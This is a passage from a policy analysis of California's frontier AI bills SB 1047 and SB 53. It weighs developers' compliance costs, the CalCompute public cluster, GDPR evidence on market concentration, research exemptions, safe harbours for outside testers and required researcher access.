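The free computing is worth $3 million to the university, three times what it pays for compliance, but it helps with compliance only if the university already had the $3 million and can spend the savings on lawyers. Most of the academics surveyed in 2024 had no budget for cloud computing. For them, free computing would provide chips but no extra cash, and the $1 million for compliance would have to come out of the money for staff.

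Legal uncertainty can also favour large companies by reducing the supply of open-weight models. A company that sells access to a model can set aside some of the income for legal risk. Publishing the weights usually brings in much less, so a smaller risk is enough to keep them private. A public cluster doesn't affect that decision. The state could try to train a replacement, but *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a budget that paid for a full run would, three years later, pay for only a fourteenth of one.

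SB 53 reduced the uncertainty by leaving out liability for what third parties do with a model. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted the bill to go further. Their letter, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis, *SB 53*, asked for a statement that a developer has no duties over models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The enacted text doesn't include that statement.

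### What compliance costs

The evidence on what the California bills would cost developers is poor. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) covers only costs to the state. Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a consultancy report published by CalChamber, predicts that SB 1047 would cause substantial parts of California's AI industry to close or leave, but gives no figure for compliance costs. The prediction is based largely on legal uncertainty, such as whether researchers' salaries would count towards the $100 million threshold. The bill's definition referred only to the cost of computing, so salaries probably would not have counted.

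Estimates for other rules give a rough idea of compliance costs. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated what a developer would pay to meet the strictest requirements then being negotiated in Europe for general-purpose models. The cost was about €824,000 for a model trained with 10^24 operations, or 1.34% of the total investment in the model, and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26, or 0.07%. These figures cover internal testing, outside evaluation, documentation and a quality management system.

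The Future Society, an advocacy group that wanted stricter rules, had an interest in showing that compliance was cheap. Some of its assumptions were cautious, including San Francisco salaries and a failed first evaluation. But it assumed that developers buy their chips, which raised the total investment in a model trained with 10^26 operations to almost €2 billion. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training such a model at about $100 million. Compliance would cost about 1.5% of that, roughly twenty times The Future Society's percentage but still small.

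*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher estimate, that compliance with the EU AI Act could make up as much as 17% of an AI system's total cost. The two estimates needn't conflict, since The Future Society's €824,000 would be 17% of the cost of a project of about €4.8 million. A fixed cost that hardly matters to a frontier developer could therefore be a serious burden on a small one.

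*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for rules that start at a high level of computing, because only a few companies can attempt a frontier training run, and an organisation that can afford one can probably afford regulatory scrutiny too. This is a good answer to the complaint about direct costs, but it doesn't help a university that loses access to a regulated company's weights.

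The closest figures for SB 53 are estimates for an early draft of the RAISE Act. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, had several language models read the draft and estimate how much work it would require. The estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours for later years. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a Californian study of privacy rules, the first year would cost about $110,000 to $280,000. Outside lawyers would charge more, but SB 53 has no equivalent of the yearly audits in that draft.

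These numbers are very uncertain. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, had already tried the method on a proposed federal rule requiring AI developers to report to the Commerce Department. The government's estimate was 333 hours per company if 15 companies had to report, which trade groups called far too low. Estimates from three language models were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours. Official estimates can also be wrong in either direction. Federal auditors found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

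Even if the estimates are far too low, compliance would cost frontier developers little compared with training. Ten times the highest estimate for the RAISE draft would be $2.8 million, less than 3% of the cost of a $100 million training run. The same expense could end a $5 million university project if the law applied to it.

### Evidence from European privacy law

The best measured evidence that regulation can help large technology companies comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied more than 27,000 websites around May 2018, when regulators began enforcing the GDPR. They recorded which outside vendors each site used for services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement.

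A week after enforcement began, the sites were using 15% fewer vendors, and concentration among vendors had risen by 17%. Sites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, particularly those owned by Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, though in advertising it was still 6.3% higher than before.

The recovery is hard to interpret because use of these vendors had been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group. Regulators also issued few fines in 2018, and none in this industry until the end of 2020. Strict enforcement might have had a larger or longer-lasting effect.

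The study also points to a cause other than compliance costs. Websites chose which vendors to drop, and they may have favored large vendors because they thought these offered better products or less legal risk. A small vendor could have complied fully and still lost customers, and free servers wouldn't have brought them back. Something similar could happen in AI if a hospital's lawyers feel safer with a model from a large company, and public computing can't do much to change that.

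*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the GDPR and finds modest average costs. One study found that technology firms' profits fell by 2.1%. Another found that firms stored 26% less data but their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. Small firms bore the costs and large firms benefited from the resulting concentration, a finding the review considers more robust than the size of the costs. It recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies.

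The GDPR is an imperfect guide to the California bills because it applies to small websites as well as to Google, while the bills apply to only a few large companies. The studies support the complaint that regulation entrenches large companies when a law treats developers of all sizes alike, but they provide much less evidence about a law that only a few companies have to follow.

### Could a public cluster push a university over the threshold?

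Li feared that greater public investment would eventually bring academic models under SB 1047. According to *SB 1047*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, developers would have had to value their computing at average cloud prices. A university using a free public cluster could therefore still have passed the $100 million threshold.

No project was likely to get enough computing from a public program for a run of 10^26 operations, which would have occupied the whole NAIRR Pilot at its 2024 peak for about two years. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to an earlier version of that bill, estimated that such a run would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars, already below the cost threshold in the previous bill, SB 1047.

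SB 53 has no cost threshold, so falling prices make Li's scenario more likely. If 10^26 operations cost $80 million in 2025 and the price fell by an assumed 30% a year, the same run would cost about $13 million in 2030. A few universities could cover that by pooling their grants or cluster time. SB 53 also counts the compute used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer, so a project that kept improving one model could cross the compute threshold gradually.

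It is less clear why universities would want to train a model of that size. It would probably be far behind the frontier by 2030, and they might be able to download a better one for free. Based on the RAISE estimates, the first year of compliance would cost at most about 2% as much as the training run. A university could avoid the transparency report by sharing the model only with outsiders who were mainly developing or evaluating it, because SB 53 doesn't count that as deployment. A university with more than $500 million in revenue would still have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

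So under SB 53, Li's scenario is possible in the long run but unlikely to be expensive. The University of California doesn't seem to have found it alarming, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the university as a supporter of the bill. The committee doesn't give the university's reasons, and it warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

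### The case for paying for hardware anyway

If a few companies dominate frontier AI mainly because hardware is expensive, CalCompute addresses a larger cause of concentration than any change to the safety rules could. Chips make up at least half the cost of developing a frontier model, while the estimates for compliance are below 2%. Repealing SB 53 would bring a university little closer to training a frontier model.

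The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's reason for SB 53's cluster was that academics lack the computing power to keep up with frontier AI. A Senate committee had given much the same reason for SB 1047's cluster. The Assembly committee didn't describe the cluster as compensation for the safety rules.

A public cluster could also make those rules more effective. SB 53 relies on companies to describe their own risk assessments, without outside audits. Researchers with enough hardware could try a company's published testing method on open-weight models and see whether it misses dangerous abilities. If customers choose large vendors out of legal caution, as some websites may have done after the GDPR, independent public evidence that a small developer's model is safe might also help that developer.

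The main reply is that academics need access to models and data more than they need chips. A researcher with chips still can't run a model whose weights are private. Without the training data, researchers also can't easily tell whether a model solved a test question or had seen the answer before.

The reply is strongest for checks on the newest commercial models, because hardware can be useless without access to them. It is weaker for research on how models learn or whether a test is reliable, which academics can often do with older or smaller models. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that any given level of capability quickly becomes cheap. A modest cluster can therefore support research on abilities that only frontier models had a few years earlier, though the results may not apply to the latest models.

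### Remedies aimed at the complaint itself

Legislators have several alternatives to public computing, and most of them cost the state very little.

| Remedy | Lowers universities' compliance costs? | Protects the supply of open weights? | Helps outsiders test private models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public computing | No | No | Very little |
| Size thresholds | Yes, for those below them | Only from developers below them | No |
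| Research exemptions | Yes | Only for universities' own models | No |
| Safe harbours for outside testing | No | No | Yes, if they can already use the model |
| Required researcher access | No | No | Yes |

Size thresholds are the usual way to spare small companies the fixed costs of regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the final report of Newsom's expert group, gives the example of a federal recordkeeping rule that exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue. Wiener raised SB 53's revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns.

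Exempting small developers is risky because a small company may build a dangerous model. CalChamber, which had opposed SB 1047 partly because of its effect on startups, joined the two other groups in complaining that SB 53 focused on large developers. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built an influential model while relatively small, and said they had taken the same position on SB 1047. A legislature can't fully satisfy both concerns, since every exemption for small developers leaves some models with fewer safeguards.

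Revenue is also a poor measure of how much AI work an organisation does. The expert group warned that a threshold based on company size could include large, established companies that were only experimenting with AI. A revenue threshold could also include a university that earns most of its money from tuition, hospitals and research grants. The original RAISE Act avoided this problem by covering developers that spent more than $100 million a year on computing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. New York later replaced that test with the same two tiers as SB 53.

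Research exemptions would address Li's point about academic models most directly. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that the New York law exempts accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they engage in academic research, but SB 53 does not. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). European rules have a narrower exemption for general-purpose models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as Nemko Digital's *Webinar Report* explains.

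An exemption doesn't make a university's model less dangerous if somebody steals or misuses it. A company might also try to move risky work into a university partnership. New York's wording limits this by covering only academic research, but courts or regulators may have to decide whether a jointly funded project qualifies.

A *safe harbour* is a legal promise that researchers who test a model in good faith and follow certain rules for reporting what they find won't be sued or lose their accounts. Safety researchers may need to try to get around a model's safeguards, which AI companies' terms of service often forbid. SB 53 lets companies share a model for evaluation without triggering the duties that come with deployment, but it doesn't protect the evaluators. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that the bill's whistleblower protections don't cover outside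 testers and auditors either.

*Required researcher access* would go further than a safe harbour, which would not pay for tests or give researchers access to a model that a company refuses to share. SB 53 makes large developers describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but it doesn't require them to give any independent academic access. A stronger law could make them give approved researchers free use of a model, or supervised access to its weights. The European Union's Digital Services Act similarly requires very large online platforms to give vetted researchers data for studying certain risks to society.

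Unlike public computing, requiring large developers to give researchers access to their private models would place most of the cost on those developers. The state would have to decide who qualifies and settle disputes, and each additional person with access to private weights would increase the risk of a leak. CalCompute could help by hosting isolated machines on which researchers test a company's model without being able to copy it. The machines would need much stronger security than an ordinary university cluster, and the state would still need a law or an agreement to bring the companies' models onto them.
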